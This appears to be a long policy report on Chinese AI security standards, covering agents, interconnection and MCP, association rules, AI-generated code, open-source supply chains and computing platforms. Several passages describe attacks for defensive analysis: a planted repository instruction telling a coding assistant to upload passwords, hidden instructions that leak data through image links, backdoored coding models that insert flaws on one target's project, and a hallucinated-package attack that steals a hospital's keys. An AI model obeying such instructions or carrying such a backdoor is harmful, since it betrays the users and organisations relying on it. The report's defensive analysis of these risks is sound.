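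Providers may also lose some of the flexibility they had under the 2024 chatbot document, which accepted equivalent measures as well as plans to comply later. Inspectors must be able to verify every requirement in a mandatory standard, which limits what the drafters can write. "The agent shall resist prompt injection" is too vague to inspect, so the drafters would need to specify either a safeguard, such as a gateway for tool calls, or a maximum success rate for a set of test attacks.

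A binding rule has a large advantage for companies that want to be careful. A confirmation step makes an assistant slower, so a provider that adds one alone may lose users to a competitor. If every provider has to add it, none loses users to a competitor over it.

On the other hand, a bad requirement would bind everyone. Zhao writes that the technology, business models and division of labour for agents have not settled. The drafters might write detailed rules for assistants that tap through phone screens, and by 2028 most agents might call other software directly instead. TC260 took three months to get its practice guideline from public draft to final text, so it can correct a guideline fairly quickly, but a mandatory standard would take much longer to fix. The safest course is to make a few requirements binding, such as a working stop function and a record of actions, and leave the rest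 to guidelines.

### The interconnection standards

The second national committee is the AI subcommittee of China's information technology standards committee. Its series on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026, came out in June 2026. GB/Z documents are non-binding guiding technical documents, although news reports usually call them national standards. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) reported eight documents in the series, but Xinhua and MIIT later reported seven.

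CESI led the work under MIIT's guidance. MIIT's explanation of the series, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列国家标准解读* (2026), describes the parts as steps in a single process. A travel assistant that needs a hotel would go through them roughly as follows:

1. A registration service checks the assistant, opens an account for it, and issues an identity code and a credential. Each code belongs to only one agent.
2. The hotel's agent has registered in the same way and has published a description of what it can do.
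3. The assistant searches these descriptions through a discovery service and finds the hotel's agent.
4. The two agents verify each other's identity before they exchange anything else.
5. They work out the booking, either directly or in a group with other agents.
6. If one of them needs an outside tool, such as a room database, it calls the tool in a standard format.

The registration service can later lock or cancel an agent's account, which could become a powerful control. If an agent starts sending fraudulent requests, every agent that checks its credential could refuse to deal with it. But the control works only on registered agents, and a criminal can run an agent without a code. It also gives whoever runs the service considerable power over which agents can do business.

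The committee has started to put the series into practice. At a meeting in July, it handed out the first nodes for issuing identity codes, according to Xinhua. CESI's deputy head, Liu Xiangang, said standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them would come next. Both subjects are closely related to TC260's work on security.

### The industry ministry's own committee

MIIT's own AI committee, MIIT/TC1, launched a project on general security requirements for agents, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency. The project covers almost the same subject as the CAC's mandatory standard. The report adds that CAICT has built a test bed that covers agents' protocols, performance, cooperation and security.

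In autumn 2026, MIIT was also planning standards for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The American company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools. Connecting ten agents to 20 tools could take 200 separate pieces of software, one for each pairing, but a shared protocol reduces that to 30, one for each agent and one for each tool.

The same convenience helps attackers, because a malicious tool that follows the protocol can connect to all ten agents. The ITU report gives another example, in which a hidden instruction makes an agent put private information into the address of an image link. The attacker's server receives the information when the image loads.

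MIIT's proposals include security requirements for applications that use MCP, and a classification of agent interfaces with basic requirements for each class. A report carried by Sina in October describes a consultation on whether to include these standards in the ministry's plan, although its headline calls them approved projects. They were therefore at an even earlier stage than the mandatory standard.

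China seems to be preparing for two ways of connecting agents. In its explanation of the interconnection series, MIIT argues that foreign protocols such as MCP have not won consensus and don't fully meet industry's needs. But security requirements for MCP make sense only if the ministry expects Chinese companies to keep using it.

### Association standards

Trade associations can publish standards without a ministry's approval, so they are often the first to cover a new product. In October 2025, about eight months before the mandatory project began, the China Software Industry Association released *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), on the security of agents' actions. The standard covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that carry out tasks through other companies' apps.

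This standard is stricter than most of the official guidance. An agent may not carry out actions that affect the user's property or physical safety. The examples include:

- changing a password or closing an account
- trading shares or taking out a loan
- making a payment or transfer
- signing or accepting an agreement
- deleting data permanently
- unlocking a door, safe or car

For less serious actions, such as sending a message or placing an order without paying, the agent has to alert the user and let the user stop it. An assistant could fill a shopping basket and place the order, but the user would have to pay.

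The association's standard also says that other companies' apps should not demand extra authorisation in ways that reduce the user's control over the agent. This favours companies that make assistants over companies whose apps the assistants operate. A shopping app might have good reasons to object, since an agent that compares prices for the user doesn't look at advertisements. The drafters were mainly universities, software firms and regional software associations. They didn't include the big phone makers or internet platforms, which makes those companies less likely to follow the standard.

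Other associations have focused more on what agents can do. The Internet Society of China published *Requirements of artificial intelligent agent application scenarios* (2025), and a smart-city alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district published *Technical requirements for construction of agents* (2026). Shanghai's AI industry association drafted *Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026).

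### Duplication or division of labour

TC260's July 2026 draft guideline on agent interaction overlaps with several of these documents. It covers identity checks, access control and secure communication, both between agents and between agents and tools, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). TC260 released a draft on AI browsers the same day, and USITO (2026) notes that the two drafts together address browser makers, agent providers and tool providers.

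| Subject | TC260 | Interconnection series | MIIT's industry standards | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security of agents | Mandatory standard, in preparation | None | Project on general security requirements | Software association's standard |
| Identity and access between agents | Draft guideline on interaction | Identity codes and identity management | None known | Voluntary pledge of November 2026 |
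| Calls to tools and apps | Draft guideline on interaction | Tool calls | Proposed MCP and interface standards | Software association's standard |
| Grading | Draft method for the risk of an AI application | None | None known | Shanghai draft on capability; Xinhuanet guide on strength of protection |

The overlap could burden a small company that makes a travel assistant, because four sets of documents affect how its agent calls a tool, and each may come with its own tests. The documents can also conflict. The Xinhuanet guide allows an agent to handle money if a person reviews the operation, while the software association doesn't let an agent make payments at all. An assistant that asks for confirmation and then pays would meet the guide's requirement but apparently break the association's. The three grading scales add to the confusion because each measures something different (risk, ability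 or protection).

In early July, about a month after the interconnection series came out, Han Xia of MIIT's science and technology committee for communications acknowledged that standards for agent identifiers and protocols were still not unified, according to Yicai.

But much of the overlap may be a reasonable division of labour. The interconnection series sets out how agents find and contact each other, the MCP project would secure one connection method, and the mandatory standard would set a minimum for products that reach the public. Associations can then add details for one kind of product. In July, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, recommended a similar arrangement, with industry and association standards on risk grading, security assessment and data inside a national framework, according to Xinhua. Zhao is now a vice chairman of the Internet Society of China, which publishes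 association standards.

Many organisations also take part in several of the projects. CESI led the interconnection series and is helping to draft the mandatory standard. China Mobile has already worked on agents in TC260, in MIIT's committee, in a communications industry association and at the ITU. Drafters with this overlap should notice any obvious contradiction between the standards. The market regulator and MIIT also coordinate 146 national AI standards projects under a single plan. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks this kind of central coordination reduces duplicated effort among companies.

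The division into layers works well for the interconnection series and the mandatory standard, since a company can verify another agent's identity and still build an unsafe agent. It works less well for tool calls, where TC260 and MIIT both plan security requirements for the same connection. It also doesn't explain why there are two projects on general security requirements. The most likely reason is that the CAC and MIIT each have a committee and want a role in regulating agents.

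The mandatory standard could settle some of these conflicts. Under the Standardization Law, other standards may not set technical requirements below those of a mandatory national standard. If the mandatory standard requires confirmation before every payment, no industry or association standard could drop that step. The software association could keep its ban on payments, because stricter rules remain legal. Companies would still face several documents, but they would know which requirements they had to meet. Until then, providers would be sensible to build the controls most of the documents share, such as narrow permissions, identity checks, action records and a way to stop the agent.

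### Whether the standard is the first in the world

The newspaper article that Xinhua republished calls the project the world's first mandatory national standard on agent security. That is probably right if the claim is read strictly, but the standard doesn't exist yet, and another country could still finish one before the end of 2027.

Singapore issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026, four months before China's Implementation Opinions. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on agents' identity and authorisation, which Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes as leading to a practical guide. The ITU also has a project, *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial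 Intelligence agent*. None of these is a mandatory national standard, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a country adopts them into its law.

China also uses mandatory technical standards more than many other countries do, which affects the comparison. The European Union, for example, puts binding duties in legislation and uses voluntary technical standards to help companies meet them. Its AI Act can apply to an agent even though the EU has no mandatory standard on agents. A European provider may therefore have legal duties before a Chinese one does, although the Chinese standard will probably be more specific about what an agent may do with a user's accounts and tools.

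## Generated code and open-source components

Unsafe software can enter a product when an AI model writes it or when a developer takes it from a public source. Often both happen at once, because coding assistants choose and install other people's software as they write. TC260 plans a standard for code-generation services and has a proposal on the supply chains of large models, but neither seems to have become a final standard by December 2026. For now, companies can use TC260's general standards on software supply chains and open-source code.

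### The planned standard for generated code

The plan's entry for generated code is 《人工智能代码生成服务安全要求》, or *Security Requirements for AI Code Generation Services*. SESEC described it as a draft in December 2024. TC260 doesn't appear to have published the text for public comment since then, so companies can't yet prepare for specific requirements.

There are a few clues about the content in CFi.CN's *AI开发爆发伴生安全危机 代码治理成新蓝海* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site. It summarises a research note from an unnamed institution, according to which the state approved the standard as a project in May 2026. The note lists four subjects:

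- detection of hallucinations, which in code include references to software that doesn't exist
- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a program
- sandboxes for plugins
- authentication between people and machines, presumably to confirm that a person has authorised what the assistant does

This is weak evidence. The item gives no plan number and doesn't mention TC260, and the note promotes security companies that would gain from strict rules. TC260's AI working group discussed 16 proposed national standards in the same month, so the project reported as approved may only have been proposed. If the approval is real and the project meets the government's 18-month target, it would finish around November 2027.

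The title suggests that the standard will cover companies that offer code generation as a service. It may not cover a developer who runs an open model on a laptop, although that code could have the same flaws.

### How coding models produce unsafe software

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) divides the risks into three categories: models writing insecure code, attackers manipulating the models, and downstream effects such as feedback loops when developers train new models.

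Models generate insecure code largely because of their training data. They learn from public examples, many of which are old or simplified. A database tutorial may leave out security checks to keep its example short, and thousands of programmers then copy it. A model that has seen the insecure version far more often than the secure one will tend to reproduce it. When developers publish the generated code, it can become training data for the next model, creating a feedback loop.

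The chatbot rules on training data do little about this. They exclude a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", but a collection of only insecure programs could score 0%. The draft of GB/T 45652, the data standard, would help more with the feedback loop, because it required developers to record which model had produced any AI-generated text. Developers could then leave out generated code or check it more carefully. But programmers rarely label generated code when they publish it, so the records would be incomplete.

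Models may also recommend software packages that don't exist, because the invented names resemble those of real packages. A package is a ready-made piece of software that developers download from a public registry, and most modern programs use many of them. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails and little harm is done. But the big public registries let almost anyone claim an unused name. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious packages under those names. A developer who then follows the model's suggestion will install the malicious package without seeing an error.

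Another danger is prompt injection through a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. A coding assistant reads the documentation, the comments in the code and users' problem reports. Anyone who can contribute to these can plant an instruction, such as one to upload the project's passwords before running the tests. Treating everything in the repository as information rather than instructions would solve the problem, but it would make the assistant much less useful, because many projects include a file that tells coding assistants how to build and test the software. CFi.CN lists a supply-chain attack involving Cline CLI, a coding tool, among recent incidents.

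An attacker can also tamper with the coding model. In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that attackers may alter a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or plant backdoors. A tampered coding model could write secure code in every test and insert a flaw only when it works on a particular company's project.

### Why a content filter misses these flaws

Suppose a hospital asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a patient by name. The assistant might write this:

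```
query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

Or it might write this:

```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Both versions find the right patient when a nurse types an ordinary name. The first version pastes whatever the user types straight into the database command. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every patient, and the function returns the whole table. The second version sends the name separately from the command, so the database always treats it as a name.

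Neither answer contains a forbidden keyword or any of the 31 risks in the chatbot standard, so a content filter has no basis for distinguishing them, and a human reviewer who followed that list would mark both "acceptable". The first version could later expose thousands of medical records, but its text doesn't violate anyone's privacy.

Ordinary software tests can miss the flaw too, because they check only whether the function finds the patient. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that code that doesn't work is often easy to spot, but a vulnerability in working code is much harder to find, especially for developers who know little about security. These developers are often the ones who depend most on a coding assistant.

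To find the flaw, a tester must either use software to trace the user's input through the program or run the program with hostile input. Whether code is safe also depends on where it is used. The first version may be safe in a program that accepts only names from a fixed list. A fast, outdated way of scrambling data may be fine for detecting damaged files but dangerous for storing passwords. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't take into account the program in which the code will end up.

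### What tests of coding models have found

CAICT published the full results of the main Chinese evaluation in November 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The tests covered malfunctions, such as hallucinations and faulty code, and misuse, such as requests for malware. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code.

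CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The main figures were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts try to get attack code | Working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Harm without further work | 9.5% of outputs could do real harm with no changes |
| Requests that use advanced prompt attacks | Models refused fewer than 40% |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | Models resisted 53.7% |

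Explaining code produced errors too, but CAICT considered it less open to misuse.

These percentages measure how readily a model helps an attacker, not how often an honest developer gets flawed code. A model could refuse every request for malware and still write the insecure patient search, while another could write excellent code for developers and criminals alike. TC260's standard would therefore need separate tests for misuse and for flaws. It would also need a limit on refusals, like the one in the chatbot rules, because security staff write attack code to test their own systems.

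The CAICT results are also more than a year old, and newer models are far more capable. Veracode, an American company that sells code-security tools, has more recent figures on flaws in ordinary code. Its July 2025 analysis covered more than 100 models and four programming languages, and its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) added newer models that October. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), Veracode tested 11 more models on 80 tasks.

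The models Veracode has tested over four years have an average security pass rate of 56%, which Veracode says hasn't changed. GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 models in summer 2026, passed 68% of the time, and six of the others passed between 50% and 53%. With 80 tasks, a gap of three percentage points is only two or three tasks, so the order of those six means little. Results for Java have clearly improved but are still the worst of any language tested.

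Underhill (2026) notes in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* that the models' syntax is nearly perfect, so their grasp of programming is not what makes their code insecure. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that Claude and GPT-6 were at the top of Veracode's leaderboard by late October, and describes progress as slow.

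If a program had ten functions as risky as Veracode's test tasks, a developer using GPT-5.5 should expect about three of them to be insecure. A typical program has a smaller share of insecure functions, because much of its code handles nothing an attacker can reach. Veracode also has a commercial interest in finding flaws. But even if the true failure rate were a quarter of the measured one, a company that generates thousands of functions a month would still need to check them.

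Higher scores don't necessarily mean that a model has learned to write secure software. In *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues ask whether measured gains reflect real reasoning about security or only patterns in the code that hide the vulnerability. They also criticise tests that judge security and function separately. A login page that rejects everybody, for example, is secure but unusable. Peng and colleagues built their benchmark to judge both.

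Existing benchmarks also test only a single kind of task, such as completing code, according to *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, a Peking University study (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025). A developer may use the same assistant to write a function, review a colleague's work and repair an old flaw, and the assistant may do well at one task and badly at another.

TC260 could copy the structure of its chatbot tests, with a bank of programming tasks and a pass mark. If it also copied the 90% mark for answers, none of Veracode's 11 summer models would have come close on Veracode's tasks. The committee would have to choose easier tasks, set a lower mark or test the whole service. The last option seems best. A service can scan the code for flaws and have the model repair them before the developer sees the result, and the developer's safety depends on the final code. (The chatbot standard does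 the opposite and tests the model's raw output.)

### Components from public sources

An AI product usually contains much more code from elsewhere than its own developers wrote. Framework 3.0 lists the components that can cause trouble:

- development and computing frameworks, on which developers build and run models
- operator libraries, which contain basic mathematical routines such as multiplying two matrices
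- communication libraries, which move data between chips
- protocols, which are common formats for exchanging messages
- plugins, service interfaces and skills (packages of instructions that teach an agent a task)

Any of these components may have vulnerabilities, backdoors or bad settings, or may be unreliable. TC260 puts these dangers under "component security". It uses "supply chain security" for the separate risk that foreign governments cut off chips and software. Most of the security industry uses "supply chain" for both, so a reader who looks only at TC260's supply-chain entry will miss malicious packages.

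TC260 discusses model weights under model risks rather than including them in the component list, though a company that builds on an open model depends on it as much as on any library.

The plan's proposal on the supply chains of large models might bring these subjects together. For now, companies have two general recommended standards, both from April 2024. GB/T 43698 sets software supply chain requirements for buyers as well as suppliers. GB/T 43848 gives a method for evaluating the open-source code in a software product, including its origin, its quality, any intellectual property problems, and how well the supplier manages it.

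A hospital that buys triage software can use both by writing the supply-chain requirements into the contract and asking for an evaluation of the open-source code. This works well for frameworks and libraries, which are ordinary software, but much less well for model weights. An evaluator can read a library's source code but can't review a file of several billion numbers in the same way, and a backdoor in it may show up only in the model's behaviour. China still lacks regular tests for such backdoors, as the CAC's Wang Zhiwei told CCTV News.

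### Inventories, source checks and updates

A component inventory records the name, version, supplier and licence of everything in a product. It has to include indirect components, because a package usually brings in others. A developer who chooses 40 packages may end up with several hundred. When someone discovers a flaw in an operator library, a company with an inventory can find the affected products in minutes instead of asking every team, most of which won't know about packages they never chose.

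For AI products, the inventory should also list the model weights, the original model they came from, the exact version and who modified it. Skills and plugins are harder to track because an agent may load new ones while it is running. The inventory can therefore quickly go out of date, so the company also needs a log of what each agent loads. A skill may consist only of written instructions, and a scanner for software vulnerabilities will not flag it even if those instructions tell the agent to send its files to an unauthorized recipient.

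An inventory lists a product's components but doesn't show whether they are trustworthy, so companies also need to check their sources. The usual method is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher has posted. A match shows that nobody altered the file after publication, but the publisher could still be dishonest or have written bad code. Many companies therefore let developers install packages only from an internal collection that security staff have reviewed. The file format also matters for model weights, because files in some older formats can run commands as soon as a program loads them.

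In its January 2026 draft guideline on AI applications, TC260 tells organisations to audit open-source code during development and to check for known vulnerabilities at deployment. But the quality of the audit depends on the auditor's skill, and the deployment check can't find vulnerabilities that aren't already known.

Installing updates immediately fixes old flaws sooner, but it also makes a company more likely to install a malicious update before anyone has noticed it. One sensible policy is to install fixes for serious flaws at once and wait a week or so before installing anything else, since other users will often have noticed a bad release by then. Updates to a model need more testing than most updates to a library, because a new version can change how the whole product behaves without causing any error message.

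### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a problem for every user by changing one system. It can't do this once it has published the weights, because other people have copied them, compressed them to fit smaller computers, and trained them further. Some copies run on machines with no internet connection. The company can publish a better version, but each user has to install it, and anyone who built a modified model has to repeat the work. In Framework 3.0, TC260 says one weakness of open models is that it's impossible to update and repair every copy.

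If a model writes insecure code, most of its users will want an improved version, and they can use a good inventory to find where to install it. But if a model helps people write malware, criminals will keep using the old version.

TC260 also warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms. According to Concordia AI, Jilin University dean Xiao Xi argues that models retrained to remove their safeguards can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

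Some emergency proposals would come too late to contain a model whose weights have already been published. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. Such an order could shut down a service within hours. For an open model, it could stop the developer from releasing more versions and make Chinese companies withdraw products that use it, but it couldn't reach copies on private computers or abroad.

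The same section of Framework 3.0 makes much of the case for openness by criticizing closed models. One company designs all the safeguards of a closed model. TC260 says that the rules are opaque, that outsiders have difficulty auditing them and users can't adjust them, and that the safeguards are poor at telling one situation from another. A hospital with an open model can test it as thoroughly as it likes, adapt the safeguards to medical questions and keep patient data on its own computers. It can also keep using a version it has tested, whereas the supplier of a closed model may replace a tested version at any time.

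Openness also fits TC260's wider aims. The Framework's principles include openness, cooperation and shared benefits, and it criticizes some countries for using technological monopolies and export controls to hold others back. A company that has downloaded a model has its own copy, so nobody can cut off access to it or recall it.

TC260 doesn't say which side it favours, and the right answer probably depends on what the model can do. Openness has obvious benefits for a small model that summarises documents, and there is little to misuse, but being able to withdraw a model matters much more if it can carry out a cyberattack by itself. Because publication can't be undone, an open model needs stricter testing before release than a closed one. The tests should also cover the model with its safeguards removed, because someone else will remove them soon after release. The chatbot standard has no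 such test. It also covers services for the public, so it doesn't seem to apply to a developer that only publishes weights.

### An invented package, from suggestion to installation

Suppose a developer at a hospital asks a coding assistant for a function that exports appointments to a calendar. The assistant recommends a package called medcal-sync, which the model has made up. Events then go as follows:

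1. An attacker noticed the invented name a week ago and registered it. The package exports calendars correctly and also contains a hidden script.
2. The developer installs it. The script runs during installation, copies the keys to the hospital's cloud storage and sends them to the attacker.
3. The function works, so the developer includes it in the hospital's booking system, and the system passes its tests.
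4. Nine days later, the registry discovers the script and deletes the package.

Several requirements could apply. Two come from the research note on the planned standard, so they may change or never take effect.

| Point | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers | Content filter, under the chatbot rules | None, since the answer contains nothing prohibited |
| The assistant answers | Hallucination detection, reportedly in the planned standard | Catches the name only if the check goes beyond whether the package exists |
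| Before installation | Check of the code's origin, part of GB/T 43848 | Catches it if the hospital rejects new packages from unknown publishers |
| Before release | Check for known vulnerabilities, in the January draft guideline | None, since nobody has reported the package yet |
| After the registry's discovery | Inventory, reportedly in the planned standard | Finds every product that contains the package |

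The hallucination check is less helpful than it sounds, because the simplest version only looks up each name in the registry. A week earlier this would have caught medcal-sync, but the attacker has since published a package under that name. A better check would also consider the package's age, publisher and number of users. The service could warn the developer about any package less than a month old, though this would cause some false alarms about good new software.

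The origin check matters most because it happens before the script runs. If the hospital allows only packages from its reviewed collection, the installation fails and the developer has to ask for approval. A sandbox would be a useful second defence. The reported sandbox requirement is for plugins, but a developer can also install packages in an isolated environment that contains no keys, so the script would have none to steal. This isolation is even more useful when an agent installs the packages, since there may be no person to notice a strange name.

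An attack like this can succeed even if the model rarely makes the mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant answers ten million requests a day and recommends medcal-sync in one of every 50,000, or 200 times a day. If 95% of those developers check the package and reject it, ten still install it every day. The package is available for about 16 days, from a week before the hospital's developer installs it until nine days after, so about 160 developers install it.

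Deleting the package from the registry doesn't cancel the stolen keys, so the hospital has to replace them and check whether anyone used them during the nine days. The hospital can use the inventory to trace the package to the booking system, but the theft happened on the developer's own computer. If another developer tried medcal-sync and removed it the same afternoon, the package won't be in any product inventory. The hospital will find out only if it keeps a record of every package its staff download.

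## Security of AI computing platforms

GB/T 45958-2025, a recommended TC260 standard that took effect in February 2026, covers the machines on which companies train and run AI models. An attacker who steals the keys to a company's cloud account may also reach these machines. TC260 has not finished a national standard on agents or generated code, so computing platforms are one of the areas beyond chatbots where its work is furthest along.

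### What a platform contains and what an attacker can gain

SAMR's *Security framework for artificial intelligence computing platform* (2025) defines a platform as the hardware and software that provide resources and supporting components for developing and running AI applications. Most platforms are in data centres, and others are at the "edge", meaning small sites, such as a factory, close to where people use the results.

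The hardware includes accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic AI models need. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Fast connections let thousands of accelerators train one model together, and scheduling software assigns jobs to chips. Developers work with the frameworks, libraries and storage that run above the scheduling software, and flaws in any of these can let an attacker in.

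A model's weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

TC260 lists several other dangers in Framework 3.0. An attacker may alter a model, for example by replacing its file with a backdoored version. Someone who hijacks a training job can change what the model learns or use the chips for other work at the owner's expense. An attacker can also interrupt a job or use up the platform's capacity with useless requests, possibly without access to the model.

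The last danger is that a security problem spreads between computing resources, since many customers share the same machines and some networks join data centres in different regions. The scheduler is an especially attractive target because it manages every customer's jobs. An attacker who controls it may not need to break into each customer's account.

### What GB/T 45958 covers

TC260 published a draft on 15 May 2023 and took comments until 14 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Information Security Framework*. The authorities issued the final standard on 1 August 2025, and it took effect six months later. The time from public draft to publication was more than two years, well over the government's 18-month target for the whole process. (SESEC still listed the standard as being in public consultation in December 2024,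 probably because that was the last formal stage it had completed.)

The 2023 draft was mainly a guide for engineers, covering security functions, mechanisms, modules and interfaces. Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes it as a reference for platform users too. The final text's scope still includes security functions, but the other subjects are now management and each party's duties, so it is probably more useful than the draft for writing contracts and less useful for designing a platform.

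The contents list of the final text, in an English preview from the seller ChineseStandard.net, has three main parts:

| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Security functions | Resource layer, scheduling layer, application support layer |
| Security management | Identities, cryptography, logs, monitoring, audits, risks, personal information |
| Duties | Platform provider, data provider, model provider, application provider |

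The preview has "password management" where the table has cryptography. The Chinese word *mima* can mean either, but here it more likely means cryptography.

All three parts fit into about five pages, followed by an appendix with examples of risks, so they can't contain much detail. By comparison, the test methods alone take up 13 pages of the chatbot standard, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025).

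Huawei is listed first among more than 50 drafting organisations, and CESI is second. The others include telecoms operators, two research institutes of the Ministry of Public Security, the chip company Enflame, and businesses that use AI, such as the appliance maker Midea. Huawei sells AI chips and servers, so it has the expertise to write such a standard and a commercial interest in the requirements.

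Three months before TC260's draft, the European standards body ETSI published a report with nearly the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). The two projects probably influenced each other. ETSI has since written detailed requirements, which give a good idea of the controls that could belong under the Chinese headings.

### Who is responsible for what

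Suppose a carmaker rents 64 accelerators from a cloud company for ten days. It wants to train an open model further on its repair records, so that mechanics can ask the model about unusual faults.

The cloud company is the platform provider. The carmaker is the data provider and also becomes the application provider once mechanics start using the assistant. The developer of the open model is the model provider, though the carmaker may share that role after changing the weights. GB/T 45958 has no separate role for a platform's "user" because the platform's customers fall under the other three roles.

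A sensible division would make the cloud company responsible for the chips, the scheduler and the separation of customers, and the carmaker responsible for its own accounts and the records it uploads. But some attacks involve both. If a thief uses an engineer's stolen password to download the model, the platform has correctly carried out a request from an authorised account. The carmaker failed to protect the password, but the cloud company was better placed to notice a 140-gigabyte download at three in the morning. The contract should specify who monitors for unusual downloads.

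### A training job from login to deletion

The next table lists security controls that apply as the carmaker's job moves through the platform. Most come from ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). The third column gives the GB/T 45958 headings where the controls would fit best.

| Stage | Main controls | Heading in GB/T 45958 | Particular to AI? |
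|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Verified identity, narrow permissions, no remote access with full administrator rights | Identity management | No |
| Data loading | Encrypted connection and storage, with the customer's own key | Cryptography, personal information | No |
| Scheduling | Chips and memory that other customers can't use, and a quota for each customer | Scheduling layer | Partly |
| Training | Protected chip memory, monitoring, recovery after a fault | Resource layer, monitoring | Mostly |
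| Saving the weights | Encryption, a digital fingerprint, control of outgoing traffic | Application support layer, logs | Partly |
| Deletion | Clearing the chips' memory, destroying the key | None of its own | Partly |

The first two stages are ordinary cloud security. GB/T 45958 relies on existing standards for much of this, including China's baseline for network protection and its standard for cloud services. These controls may still matter most, since an attacker with a valid login doesn't need to attack the chips.

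Scheduling is harder because several customers may share one accelerator. They can take turns on the whole chip, or the platform can give each customer a fixed part of the chip's processors and memory. ETSI recommends fixed parts but doesn't require them. Fixed parts are easier to keep separate, but each sits idle when its customer has no work for it. ETSI also says it should be difficult for one customer to find out that another exists. Otherwise, a rival carmaker could learn something from how busy the machines were.

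Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but during training a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing closes off an area of memory so that even the platform's administrators cannot read it. The connection between the main processor and the accelerator also needs protection, or an attacker could read the data on the way. Unlike a login check, these measures can protect the carmaker from a dishonest employee of the cloud company.

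The platform also has to recover from faults. Suppose each accelerator fails once in five years on average. A job on 64 accelerators would then have a failure about once every 28 days, so the carmaker's ten-day job would probably finish without one. A job on 10,000 accelerators would have a failure every four or five hours. Large training jobs therefore regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints. ETSI requires a platform that trains models to detect faults in chips, servers and the network, and to resume training once it has recovered.

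Checkpoints make theft easier, though. If the carmaker saves one every four hours, it will have 60 copies of the weights after ten days. Each needs the same protection as the final model, because a copy from day nine would be almost as useful to a thief.

A digital fingerprint of the finished weights can reveal later changes to the file, but it can't show whether training went as planned. If an attacker hijacked the job on the second day and added false repair records, the fingerprint would still match the corrupted model. The carmaker also needs a log of the data and code used in training, and it has to test the finished model.

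Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic gives the owner more time to notice a theft. At ten megabits per second, copying the 140-gigabyte model would take about 31 hours instead of 19 minutes. The carmaker's own download would take just as long unless the cloud company checked the request and raised the limit. Another option is to encrypt the weights so that only particular accelerators can decrypt them. ETSI recommends that platforms support this, and such encryption would suit the carmaker if it later put the model on computers in hundreds of garages.

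Neither the headings of GB/T 45958 nor ETSI's list of platform services includes deletion. The carmaker has to delete 60 checkpoints, its repair records and any backups. Destroying the encryption key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, but only if nobody else has the key. The cloud company also has to clear the chips' memory before the next customer uses them.

Once a model has been trained, an attacker may be able to work out sensitive information from its training data by asking it enough questions. ETSI recommends that platforms detect such attacks without looking inside the model, since a platform may run hundreds of models that belong to other companies. These attacks have no close equivalent in ordinary cloud security, because a model does not separate the records a user may see from the rest, as a database does.

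### Supply cut-offs as a security risk

TC260 also uses "security" to mean a platform's continued access to chips, software, tools and services. In Framework 3.0, TC260 accuses some countries of maliciously blocking the global AI supply chain. It calls the resulting risk of losing these supplies prominent and lists it alongside stolen weights and hijacked training jobs.

There is some logic to this, since a platform that can't run is useless whether a hacker or a government stopped it. But the remedies have little in common. Protections against hackers, such as encryption, don't help with an export ban, where stockpiles and second suppliers would.

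A cut-off would affect different parts of a platform at different speeds. A foreign cloud service could stop the same day. Installed software would probably keep working, but it might no longer get security updates, so the next serious flaw would go unpatched. Chips would last longest. If 5% of a platform's 1,000 accelerators failed each year and couldn't be replaced, about 857 would still work after three years, though competitors would have newer ones by then.

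Protecting a platform against supply cut-offs can make it harder to secure in other ways. A platform with accelerators from three manufacturers can survive the loss of one supplier, but it needs three sets of drivers and libraries that its staff must check and update. In its entry on computing risks, TC260 warns about problems that spread across resources of different origins and types. A Chinese company that replaces foreign chips gradually will have a mixed platform of this kind for several years.

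The standards give little guidance on this choice. GB/T 45958 has no heading on continuity of supply, although its clause on risk management could cover the subject. The chatbot standard no longer has the 2024 clause on chip supply chains.

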